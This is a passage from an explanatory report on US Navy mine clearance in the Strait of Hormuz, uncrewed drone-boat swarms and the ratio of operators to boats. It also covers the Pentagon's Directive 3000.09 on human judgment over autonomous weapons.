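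Nobody has said publicly where the vehicles operated from. The Gulf's three American mine-clearance ships, the Littoral Combat Ships that had replaced the retired minesweepers in Bahrain, had been in the Indian and Pacific oceans since at least early June, Hromadske reports, citing the same Financial Times account. For roughly the last 12 weeks, then, the search vehicles must have come from other ships, from small boats or from shore. The Navy hasn't explained the three ships' absence. One reason may be that they need escorts during such slow, exposed work, as Hunterbrook had warned.

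The operation therefore provides little evidence about the mine-clearance package that had done poorly in tests. The Navy may have used the same type of boat, but it apparently did much of the work without the ship, crane and mission bay that had caused many of the package's problems.

### Why search was easier to automate

Software can steer a boat along its search tracks, and mistakes at this stage are usually easy to correct. If the boat drifts off course or its sonar picture is poor, it can cover the same strip again.

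Identifying what the sonar has found takes more judgment. *Navy SEALs carried out secret operation in the Strait of Hormuz* (World Israel News, 2026) reports that the teams removed more than 200 suspicious objects from the main lane, citing what US officials told Axios. Only 11 were mines, and Iran had properly deployed just a few of those. The teams dealt with at least 17 harmless objects for every mine. If software had wrongly classified one of the 11 as harmless, a tanker could have hit it.

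A diver or a camera can get much closer to an object than a towed sonar can. A diver can also examine the object from several sides and collect intelligence about an unfamiliar mine. But Do Rzeczy's *Komandosi USA w cieśninie Ormuz. Ujawniono cel tajnej operacji* mentions strong currents, which make close work harder for divers and small submersibles.

Machines can destroy mines too. Clark named two possible systems, SeaFox and Archerfish, both small underwater vehicles that carry an explosive charge to the mine. Such expendable vehicles cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Defense News. Cost alone doesn't explain why the Navy needed divers. At an assumed $50,000 per vehicle, using one on each of the 200 objects would cost $10 million, about what the Financial Times said it could cost to insure one supertanker against war risks.

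The need to stay hidden may explain it better. The Navy's helicopters use Archerfish, but a helicopter hovering near a mine is easy to shoot at and easier to spot than a few people in an inflatable boat at night. Bill Hamblet, a retired Navy captain who served in the Gulf, told the Financial Times that a diver usually has to follow up on the sonar search. Israel Hayom (2026) calls the diver's approach the most dangerous stage.

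### No figure for vehicles per operator

None of the published accounts gives the number of vehicles each operator supervised, or the total number of vehicles, operators or sonar analysts. Hamblet called the force "very small", but a force with few boats could have been small even with two operators per boat.

The operation shows that uncrewed vehicles can help search a strait during a war. Without the missing figures, it can't show whether one person supervised one boat or five, or whether the work took fewer than the 336 people whom four Avenger minesweepers would have carried. A fair count would include the crews of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps aircraft that Cooper credited.

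Giving each operator more boats might not have made the clearance faster. If each boat finds four suspicious objects a night and the only team of divers can deal with four, a second boat doubles the operator's span of control, but the extra objects remain until a second team arrives. To judge whether this happened in Hormuz, a researcher would need to know how many boats searched at once, how many people watched them and how long each object was left before divers dealt with it.

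The average pace was slow. If the teams worked throughout the 136 days, they removed about one and a half objects a day. They may have had too few divers, or Iranian attacks may have kept them away on many nights.

### How many mines there were

The published figures differ by much more than ordinary counting errors would explain:

| Source of the figure | Mines | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CNN's sources, March | A few dozen | Laid in the strait so far |
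| International Maritime Organization, June | About 80 | Placed in key shipping lanes |
| US officials, after the clearance | 11 | Found in the main shipping lane |
| Financial Times, September | 1 | Confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey ship in May |

The estimate from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, covers more than one lane, so it doesn't directly contradict the American count of 11. The estimate could also be too high, some mines could have drifted away, or the search could have missed some. Analysts told the Financial Times that satellite pictures showed no clear evidence for some of Iran's claims. Iran gains from exaggerating the number of mines, and the United States gains from reporting that it has finished clearing them. Cooper gave no count in his announcement.

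Even a good search can leave mines behind. If *n* mines are present and the sonar finds a share *p* of them on each pass, the average number left after *k* passes is:

R = n(1 − p)ᵏ

With 80 mines and a sonar that finds 90% on each pass, on average eight remain after one pass and 0.8 after two. If its misses are random, the chance that two passes find every mine is only about 45%. A third pass raises this to 92%. In practice, the sonar may miss a mine half-buried in mud every time, so extra passes help less than calculated here.

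In May, the Navy had a usable southern route through the strait but still considered the normal lanes dangerous. By late August, it said the normal lanes were clear too, which would let ships travel in both directions at once, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). That statement did not cover the rest of the strait. Shipping executives told the Financial Times that they trusted the clearance of the southern part near Oman but were less sure about the remainder. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said only Iran knew where the mines were.

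### Working under fire

The war games had assumed that nobody would attack the clearance force, but Iran attacked ships throughout the operation. On 7 May, according to CENTCOM (2026), it launched missiles, drones and small boats as three American destroyers crossed the strait. None hit a destroyer. A mine-clearing team is easier to hit because it moves slowly and has to stay near the object it is working on. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Détroit d'Ormuz* (2026) reports Clark as saying that mine-clearing boats and helicopters can do little to defend themselves.

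Working at night made the teams harder to see but left fewer hours for the job. Losing a search boat would not have killed anyone, but it could have given Iran the sonar and any data stored aboard, as the claimed capture of the two underwater vehicles suggests.

American forces also tried to stop Iran from laying more mines. Cooper told Congress in May that more than 700 airstrikes had destroyed over 90% of Iran's roughly 8,000 mines, according to Binnie, in *CENTCOM commander says mines cleared from Hormuz shipping lanes*. That would be at least 7,200 mines, but a congressional report had estimated that Iran owned only 6,000, so the number left is very uncertain. Even if Cooper's figures are right, Iran could still have had up to 800 mines, ten times the IMO's estimate for the shipping lanes.

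### What it took to convince shipowners

A shipowner can't assume an area is safe just because the sonar record shows no mines. The sonar may have failed, as it reportedly did on some of the Navy's practice missions. People have to check the record, identify each object, confirm that the charges worked and take responsibility for sending ships through. Kevin Donegan, a retired US vice admiral, said in April that they also have to check whether there are mines in the places Iran says it has mined.

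The public had little evidence to judge the August announcement by. Harney (2026) reports in *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Mine-Free* that America's allies had already doubted Trump's claim. War-risk insurance had risen to as much as ten times its prewar price, though missiles and drones also contributed to the increase. US officials told Axios that Iranian drones or missiles hit about 2% of the more than 500 ships on the southern route in the 30 days before Trump's announcement. Maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes.

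The traffic figures don't show whether shipowners regained confidence. Nearly 1,500 commercial ships had crossed with American help by late August, according to The National (2026). CENTCOM put the total above 4,000 by the end of November, or roughly 27 a day in between. But ship-tracking data showed only 5.4 crossings a day in the last week of November, compared with 84.8 before the war, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. Tracking misses some ships because they cross with their transponders off, but both rates are well below the prewar level.

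### New mines and new claims

A cleared lane can be mined again. On 30 August US forces struck launchers on Iran's Larak Island that they said were about to fire rockets carrying mines into the strait. On 29 November an American aircraft destroyed an Iranian uncrewed boat that CENTCOM said was trying to lay mines, according to *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026). A tanker executive told the Financial Times that replacing a mine "doesn't take much", since many small boats cross the strait at night.

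Iran can create more work for the searchers without laying a mine, by claiming that a ship has hit one. Earlier in the war its Revolutionary Guards announced their attacks on tankers, but by November they were saying that the ships had hit mines on the southern route, according to MarineLink's *Four Oil Tankers Struck by Hormuz Explosions* (2026). On 20 November they reported a mine strike near the Omani port of Khasab, but British maritime authorities reported that an unidentified projectile had hit a tanker there, according to Shafaq News' *Tanker hit naval mines near Oman, IRGC says* (2026). Iran claimed five more mine strikes on 1 December, two of them that night, according to MarineLink's *Two Oil Tankers Hit Sea Mines in Hormuz, Iran Says* (2026).

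By early December no authority had confirmed any of these mine strikes. British authorities counted 20 attacks on ships between 1 November and 3 December, according to 24ur's *Na treh tankerjih v Hormuški ožini odjeknile eksplozije*, and experts suspected that Iranian attacks had caused the explosions Iran blamed on mines. CENTCOM says the main routes remain clear, but it must keep searching them to be confident of that.

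Repeat searches should be easier than the first. The teams have already removed more than 200 objects from the main lane, and operators can compare each new sonar record with an older one and examine only what has changed. With fewer objects to examine, one person could more plausibly supervise several boats on these patrols than during the original clearance.

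## One sailor and several drone boats

The Navy hasn't said how many uncrewed boats each operator supervised in the Strait of Hormuz, but it has claimed since 2014 that one sailor can manage a group. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds the Navy's long-term research, first made the claim. ONR worked with small patrol boats that guard ships and harbours, not mine hunters.

### Thirteen boats on the James River

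For two weeks in August 2014, ONR ran tests on the James River in Virginia. Engineers fitted ordinary Navy patrol boats with CARACaS, a kit of circuit boards and software adapted from a NASA system for Mars rovers. The main exercise, as Tucker (2014) describes it in *Inside the Navy’s Secret Swarm Robot Experiment*, went roughly like this:

1. A helicopter crew saw a suspicious boat approaching a large ship and raised the alarm.
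2. The escort boats picked up the intruder on their own radar and infrared sensors.
3. Software steered them into a ring around the intruder while keeping them clear of each other.
4. The boats warned the intruder with loudspeakers and flashing lights, and the ship moved away.

The supervising sailor watched a radar picture of the area and needed to take over only if a boat didn't respond as expected. According to the Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014), some boats carried weapons, including a heavy machine gun, but a sailor had to initiate any shot. The human was therefore on the loop for steering and in the loop for firing.

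Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, who ran ONR, told reporters that the manoeuvre had once needed 40 people and now needed one. The 40 seems to count only the boats' crews, because he said a small patrol boat normally takes three or four sailors, and 13 boats would need at least 39. Neither number includes the helicopter crew who found the intruder. Klunder also said that monitoring a patrol boat with the kit takes one sailor. If he meant one sailor for each boat, the test cut the crews from about 40 people to 13.

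It also isn't clear how many of the boats steered themselves. Tucker describes all 13 as uncrewed and highly autonomous. ONR's announcement says that up to 13 boats used "either autonomous or remote control". Naval Technology reports that five uncrewed boats worked together, alongside crewed and remote-controlled ones. If that account is right, one person can't have run all 13, because a remote-controlled boat normally needs its own driver.

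The difference matters for the tactic. If *n* boats space themselves evenly around an intruder at a distance *r*, the gap between neighbours is:

g = 2r sin(π/n)

Thirteen boats surrounding a vessel at 200 metres leave gaps of 96 metres, while five leave gaps of 235 metres, which a speedboat could easily get through. To narrow the gaps to 96 metres, five boats would have to move in to about 82 metres from the vessel, which might be carrying explosives.

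Klunder expected the system to be fully operational in 2015 and foresaw groups of 20 or 30 boats. ONR's demonstration in 2016 used four.

### How four boats divided a patrol

That test took place on the lower Chesapeake Bay in the autumn of 2016. In 2014 the boats had all done the same job, surrounding one intruder. This time they had to patrol a large area and deal with intruders at the same time, so the software had to give them different jobs.

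According to the Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016), when an unknown vessel entered the area, the software chose one boat to approach it quickly and classify it as harmless or suspicious. Other boats helped track it, and the rest kept patrolling. Defense Daily adds that the four boats shared a picture of the area and that a second intruder entered a few minutes after the first.

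A second intruder makes the choice harder. In a hypothetical case, boat A is two minutes from the first intruder and boat B is three minutes away. If A goes and the second intruder then appears two minutes from where A was and nine from B, the second intruder goes unchecked for nine minutes. If B goes instead, neither intruder waits more than three minutes. The software can't predict where the next vessel will appear, so it has to keep some boats spread out and reassign them as things change.

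The supervisor received status updates and didn't have to assign these jobs, which is the main reason to think one person could supervise all four boats. But nobody has published evidence that one person did. ONR refers to a single human supervisor, while Kirk Moore of the trade magazine WorkBoat refers to "human supervisors".

The supervisor's job would also get harder as more vessels entered the area. If each suspicious vessel ties up one drone boat, four of them leave no boats free to patrol. When a fifth appears, the supervisor, who has had little to do all day, has to make a difficult decision quickly about which vessel to stop following.

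### What the Navy demonstrated and what it announced

The Navy has since extended the claim to control centres far from the boats. In April 2025 its engineers took Vesuvius, a system for controlling uncrewed vehicles, to a Portuguese test centre at Tróia. Holloway (2025) reports in *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center* that the US 6th Fleet then controlled boats there from a temporary operations centre in Naples. Naples is about 2,000 kilometres from Tróia, so this is good evidence that an operator can be far from the boats.

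Holloway also writes that the test validated one operator's ability to manage several vehicles in the air, on the surface and underwater. The evidence for this is much weaker. The article comes from the organisation that developed the system, and it doesn't give the number of vehicles or operators, or of the people in Portugal who launched and looked after the boats. One engineer said that Vesuvius would let the Navy do much more without extra personnel, but this can't be checked without those staffing numbers.

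Leviathan, another Navy software package, combines steering, control, perception and target recognition. Eight small boats used it to operate with minimal human input, according to Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm*. The Navy said the software allows "a single operator to manage multiple unmanned vessels", but didn't say how many operators the eight boats had.

Some Pentagon officials weren't convinced that the Navy needed its own software. In April 2025 the office behind Leviathan announced a successful test of control software for drone boats, possibly Leviathan itself. According to a report that August by David Jeans of Reuters, the deputy defence secretary's chief of staff replied online that he expected changes to the programme and suggested that it duplicated other work.

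The clearest operator-to-boat ratio comes from a demonstration by the Pentagon's Joint Staff, in which one operator directed three boats to swarm a target. MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats*, an opinion column in favour of the technology, says that the operator was "either in-the-loop or on-the-loop". An in-the-loop operator, approving each boat's moves, may have been close to the limit with three, whereas an on-the-loop operator, who gave a single order and watched, could perhaps have managed more.

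Companies make similar claims. In 2026 Hivemind, a program from the American company Shield AI, directed two models of drone boat off Pingtung in Taiwan. According to TechRadar's *Hivemind AI software carries out first on-water 'swarming test' in Taiwan mission*, it planned its own route from radar, cameras and ship-tracking signals, found an object and sent the boats to guide another ship away from it. The account relies on Shield AI and the boats' manufacturer, Thunder Tiger, and the exercise was staged, so the software didn't face a real opponent.

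| Test | Boats | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| James River, 2014 | Up to 13, perhaps only five of them working together autonomously | 1, according to Klunder |
| Chesapeake Bay, 2016 | 4 | One or more |
| Portugal, 2025 | More than one | Not published |
| Leviathan | 8 | Not published |
| Joint Staff demonstration | 3 | 1 |
| Taiwan, 2026 | At least 2 | Not published |

None of these accounts gives the number of support staff. The OFFSET swarm had one commander but needed 13 or 14 people, so support staff could easily outnumber operators in these cases too.

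### From four boats to about 400

The Navy's inventory of small uncrewed boats grew from four to nearly 400 during 2025, Rear Admiral Christopher Alexander said in DefenseScoop's *Navy ramping up sea drone arsenal*. He expected it to reach nearly 500 in 2027. The best-documented model is BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a speedboat about five metres long.

Most of the boats probably spend little time on operations. The U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (August 2025) still described the Navy as experimenting with them. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2026, Senator Rick Scott complained that a Pentagon initiative had forced the Navy into a one-time purchase, and that the Navy had then planned to cut the funding to zero (*To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*).

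The first figures from the war with Iran suggest that few GARCs were at sea at once. By 26 March, 26 days into the war, they had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on patrol, according to Military Times' *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (2026). That is about 17 hours a day for all the boats together, at an average of about five knots, which two boats taking turns could have done. The Navy therefore had little need for one operator to run several at once.

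### Two accidents off California

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical treatment. The Navy preliminarily found that the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy wouldn't tell DefenseScoop whether a person had sent the command or a fault had caused it. The Maritime Executive attributes the command to a person.

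The next month, a Saronic boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix its software problem, a BlackSea boat hit its side at speed, rode over the deck and landed back in the water. Jeans, whose sources included a person with direct knowledge, reports that software failures and human error caused both accidents. One problem was that the boats' onboard systems didn't communicate properly with software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. It didn't explain the pause or the accidents, so it isn't certain that L3Harris's software caused them.

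In 2014 Klunder had described three fail-safes for ONR's boats, one of which made a boat stop if it lost contact. That fail-safe wouldn't have prevented either accident in 2025. In June the boat was still in contact and received a command it shouldn't have. The people on the support boat needed a safeguard that kept the engine off regardless of any commands the boat received, such as a switch that physically disconnects the engine during a tow. In July one boat had already stopped, which put it in the path of another.

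An operator could have prevented the July collision by stopping the moving boat, but might have had very little time. A boat at 30 knots covers 15 metres a second. If it is 300 metres from an obstacle, the operator has less than 20 seconds to notice the danger, select the right boat and send the command, because the boat also needs time to slow down. Operators busy with a stalled boat are likely to miss the danger, much as those in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment overlooked vehicles that needed them. The moving boat therefore has to avoid obstacles by itself. Nobody has said publicly whether its software failed to detect the stalled boat or wasn't set to avoid it.

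A stop command also needs a separate route to the engine. If the command passes through the same software that has failed, it may fail too. When the boats come from two manufacturers and the control software from a third company, the command can also get lost at any connection between their systems.

The Navy had further problems in early 2026, when a GARC became inoperable during a failed test in the Middle East, a source told Reuters.

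### New units and a ship with no crew

In January 2026 the Navy announced three new divisions for uncrewed surface vessels, based in San Diego (Fletcher, 2026, *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*). It had also created a career path for officers in this field. One new unit, Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32, used GARCs to play the enemy in a NATO exercise in the Baltic that June. Its sailors include robotics warfare specialists, a new job category, who operate and maintain the boats (Keenan, 2026, *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026*). The Navy hasn't published how many sailors the division has for each boat.

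A count of sailors would leave out any contractors operating the boats. Rebecca Gassler, who buys the Navy's robotic systems, told the Senate hearing that her office had recently awarded three contracts under which companies operate vessels for the Navy. At the same hearing, Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, the Navy's director of surface warfare, said that uncrewed vessels "require trained professional sailors".

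Small drone boats have also carried out combat missions. In June 2026 a Corsair, made by Saronic, helped to recover two American helicopter crew near the Strait of Hormuz, and in July three Corsairs struck a naval base at Bandar Abbas, according to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026). The missions show that the boats can work in a war, but no public account gives the number of operators. A single strike also needs much less support than a patrol that lasts for weeks.

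The Navy plans to define "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which set out what a crewed or uncrewed unit may do without waiting for orders. An operator would have to make fewer decisions for a boat with a higher level, so could supervise more boats. But it would also take the operator longer to learn of a bad decision.

Seahawk, one of the Navy's larger uncrewed vessels, is 42 metres long. It left for the Middle East with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt in autumn 2026, the first time a medium uncrewed vessel had deployed with a carrier group. Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) dates the departure to late September, while The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives 8 October. The Navy has not disclosed the vessel's name or what it carries, according to Shephard Media's *Who commands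 the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*. Leidos, which developed the vessel, and an unnamed source identified it as Seahawk.

A carrier group with one Seahawk can show whether an uncrewed vessel keeps up with warships for months, which is a necessary first step, but not whether one operator can manage several vessels. Trinque expects crewed ships to control uncrewed ones in the hardest combat conditions. The operators would then take up space on a warship, and the uncrewed vessels would lose their supervisors if that warship were sunk.

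### Collision rules and traffic

A boat that can steer itself still has to avoid other vessels. The international collision regulations, known as COLREGs, require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing. When two power-driven vessels are on crossing courses, the one with the other on its right must keep out of the way. The other vessel should hold its course and speed, at least until it is clear that the first isn't giving way.

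Software can work out whether two vessels are going to meet. If **r** is the other vessel's position relative to the boat and **v** is its relative velocity, the time until they are closest and the distance between them at that moment are:

t = −(**r** · **v**)/|**v**|²

d = |**r** + **v**t|

Suppose a drone boat is heading north at 20 knots. A ship three nautical miles east and three north of it is heading west at the same speed. Then t is 0.15 hours, or nine minutes, and d is zero, so they will collide. The ship is on the drone boat's right, so the drone boat must give way, usually by turning right and passing behind the ship.

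This calculation is easy, but predicting what the people on the other ship will do is harder. A fishing boat may turn suddenly to follow its nets, and a ferry captain may radio to suggest a different manoeuvre. The captain may also not have seen the drone boat, since merchant crews aren't looking for one. Lieutenant Sarah Weinstein, who commands Division 32, says spotting an uncrewed boat is the first difficulty even for the warships that train against hers.

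Stopping by default can cause an accident in harbour traffic, even though it works for a search boat in empty water. A boat that should hold its course and speed may confuse the other vessel by stopping, and a boat that stops in a shipping lane becomes an obstacle.

Leidos says that Seahawk has shown it can navigate by the rules for avoiding collisions (OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos*, 2026). The company says it can also avoid restricted areas and switch to another communications link if the main one fails (ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*, 2026). Neither account reports how often a person had to intervene.

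That rate largely determines the number of operators. In a hypothetical example, one person supervises four boats, each encounter that the software can't settle takes three minutes of attention, and the operator should be busy no more than 70% of the time.

| Water | Difficult encounters per boat per hour | Work per hour for four boats | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | 0.5 | 6 minutes | 1 |
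| Coast | 2 | 24 minutes | 1 |
| Busy strait | 6 | 72 minutes | 2 |
| Harbour entrance | 12 | 144 minutes | 4 |

The span of control falls from four boats to one as traffic grows, although the boats and software are the same in every row. These are averages, so even the operator on the coast will sometimes have two encounters at once. A navy that wants one operator for four boats would need extra people near ports, or could hand each boat to a separate operator for the first and last few miles.

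The California tests provide little evidence about this because the Navy develops its boats there in closed-off areas, which protect the public but remove most of the traffic that would keep an operator busy.

### Keeping the boats running

Someone also has to maintain the boats. On a crewed ship, sailors notice a leaking pipe or a strange smell and fix the cause before the engine fails. In 2021 lawmakers worried that nobody had shown the machinery on larger uncrewed vessels could run for weeks or months without people, according to USNI News' *Navy to Expand Land-Based Testing for Unmanned Vessels* (2021). They slowed the Navy's plans to arm such vessels with missiles but supported more work on reliability.

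Leidos designed Seahawk's machinery to run for months without a crew or maintenance, but the published evidence covers shorter periods. Seahawk's sister ship, Sea Hunter, travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles by itself from Hawaii to California in 2026. That distance takes about six days at 14 knots, which is roughly the average speed implied by Leidos's totals for all its autonomous vessels. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, has said that uncrewed systems in the Pacific may have to cross 5,000 nautical miles, which would take about 15 days at the same speed. If a vessel breaks down halfway, another ship has to bring a repair crew or tow it.

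Fuel is also a problem. In September a destroyer practised refuelling Seahawk at sea. Longer deployments will require regular refuelling at sea, each time from a crewed ship with people to handle the fuel line.

Gassler said the Navy planned to spend about $6.2 billion on medium vessels and expected that to cover about 70 of them, including upkeep over an assumed five-year life. That is nearly $90 million per vessel, but she didn't say how much of it would pay for people.

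Each small boat needs less work, but there are far more of them. Suppose the Navy keeps 40 of its 400 boats at sea around the clock. Operators work eight-hour shifts, and each boat needs eight hours of maintenance a day.

| Boats per operator | Operators over a full day | Maintainers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 8 | 15 | 40 | 55 |

Going from one boat per operator to four saves 90 people, but going from four to eight saves only 15 more. Once each operator supervises four boats, the Navy would save more people, 20, by halving the maintenance each boat needs. Its robotics warfare specialists can supervise boats or repair them, but they can't do both at the same time.

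## The Pentagon's rule on human judgment over weapons

Some of the drone boats in the Navy's 2014 river test carried guns, but a sailor had to initiate any shot. US policy doesn't require a human in the loop every time a weapon fires, though many people believe it does. The policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also sets no limit on how many vehicles one operator may supervise, and it doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles.

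The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that it was "not a major policy change". In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to finish it and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

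### What "appropriate levels" of judgment means

A Pentagon directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording dates from 2012, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls it a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither version of the directive defines "appropriate levels".

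According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), human judgment in this sense requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It doesn't require manual control or a human in the loop, so the weapon can then operate by itself. For example, a commander could check that a stretch of sea has no civilian traffic and then activate armed boats there for two hours against enemy drone boats. The commander would have exercised judgment over the use of force without seeing any individual target. Whether that is enough judgment depends on the weapon, the traffic and the length of time, and the directive gives no figures for any of them.

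The rule does set other conditions. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request input from the operator. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. But the rule doesn't ban any type of weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports".

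Officials may have added to the confusion. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That statement describes the department's current practice, which the directive would allow it to change.

### Classes of weapon and the senior review

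The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target once somebody has activated the weapon:

| Class | Who selects targets | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects individual targets or a specific group | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can stop it | Required, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

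A "specific group" means something like a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, not a general type of target such as every tank of a certain model. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software can still find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. The human is therefore in the loop for selecting the target, but not necessarily for anything else. With an operator-supervised weapon, the human is on the loop, as the Patriot crews in Iraq were.

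Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that testing covers realistic conditions, including possible enemy interference.

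Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, or if they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Both exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, broadly equipment rather than people. In an urgent case, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review, but the waiver doesn't cover the basic rule on human judgment.

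### Applying the directive to four vehicles

The directive exempts unarmed platforms, whether a person or software drives them, so one soldier could supervise 50 unarmed supply trucks without breaking this rule. A truck would lose the exemption if the Army mounted a machine gun on it.

A boat that tows a sonar is exempt for the same reason, even if a helicopter crew later uses its data to attack a mine. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system. Software that sorts sonar contacts might then come under the directive if it sent its list straight to a mine-destroying vehicle.

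The directive is less clear about vehicles that destroy mines. It exempts mines, but this most naturally refers to mines that American forces lay, not to the weapons they use against mines laid by others. A charge that an operator guides to its target through a cable, as helicopter crews do with the Navy's current neutraliser, probably falls under a separate exemption for manually guided munitions. If the planned Barracuda payload counts as a weapon system, it would fit the semi-autonomous class, because an operator directs the explosion. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate Pentagon dictionary.

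A later version that destroyed every mine it recognised would select its own targets, making it an autonomous weapon. The Navy might avoid the senior review by arguing that the vehicle was only defending other drone boats, but that would be hard to argue for a vehicle clearing a lane for oil tankers.

The fourth vehicle is an armed boat whose operator supervises several others. The directive applies, and the boat's class depends on what the operator can tell it to do:

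| Order to the boats | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at this vessel | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack these six vessels and divide them among yourselves | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any vessel of this type in the area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoot down drones that attack you, unless the operator stops you | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

A boat designed to accept the third order needs the review even if its operator normally gives the first. Whether the fourth order requires review is less certain when the attacker is a speedboat with people aboard, because the directive again relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define materiel.

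The directive also doesn't specify how many armed boats one operator may supervise. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures change substantially. The number of boats per operator isn't on that list, so raising it from two to eight wouldn't clearly require a new review. However, commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and its operators' training. If the Navy had tested only two boats per operator, a commander who assigned eight might be breaking that rule.

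### When one person approves many requests

Suppose each armed boat sends its operator 15 requests an hour for permission to fire. The last column uses the 70% limit on busy time from the laboratory studies.

| Boats | Requests per hour | Seconds for each | Seconds for each at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 240 | 168 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 42 |
| 8 | 120 | 30 | 21 |
| 16 | 240 | 15 | 10.5 |

If a proper check takes 45 seconds, an operator with four boats spends 45 minutes of every hour on checks, which is already slightly too much. With eight boats, the checks would take 90 minutes an hour, so the operator has to let requests wait, get help or check less carefully. When enemy boats are approaching, the operator is most likely to check less carefully, and automation bias makes that easier. An operator with 16 boats has about as long for each decision as the Patriot crews had for a veto.

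Suppose that 5% of the requests concern the wrong target. With eight boats, that is six an hour. An operator who approves everything without looking never delays a boat and always agrees with the software, but also attacks six wrong targets an hour. Speed and agreement are therefore poor evidence that someone is exercising judgment. It would be better to put known errors into a realistic exercise and count how many the operator rejects.

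The senior review could require a test like this, because before an autonomous weapon enters service, officials must verify that its controls and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. But a boat that needs its operator's permission to attack each target is semi-autonomous and doesn't need the review. It must still undergo ordinary testing, but senior officials don't have to consider whether its operator has time to think.

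Approving targets in groups can give the operator more time for each decision. If ten speedboats approach in formation, one decision that takes five minutes may be better than ten that take 30 seconds each. But a mistake then affects all ten boats, and one of them may be a fishing boat.

It is also unclear who is responsible if an operator with ten seconds to decide approves an attack on the wrong vessel. The operator approved it, but a commander assigned too many boats, and the system's designers and testers may have expected too much of its users. The directive imposes duties on all of them but doesn't specify how to divide the blame. Blaming only the operator would be unfair, because operators usually don't choose how many boats they supervise and so can't control how much time they have for each decision. An investigator would need a record of what the operator saw, how long they had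 to decide and how many other requests were waiting.

### The argument over meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments want a binding international rule requiring meaningful human control. The term has no agreed definition, but supporters usually mean that a person understands the weapon and the situation, has time to make a real decision about an attack, and can stop it. This standard is stricter than the American rule, under which a decision to activate the weapon may be enough.

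Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that the US directive treats human judgment as valuable but leaves the term ambiguous. It also warns that the United States would lose exclusive control of autonomous weapons that left the country. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive binds only the defence department, so it doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or the police and border forces.

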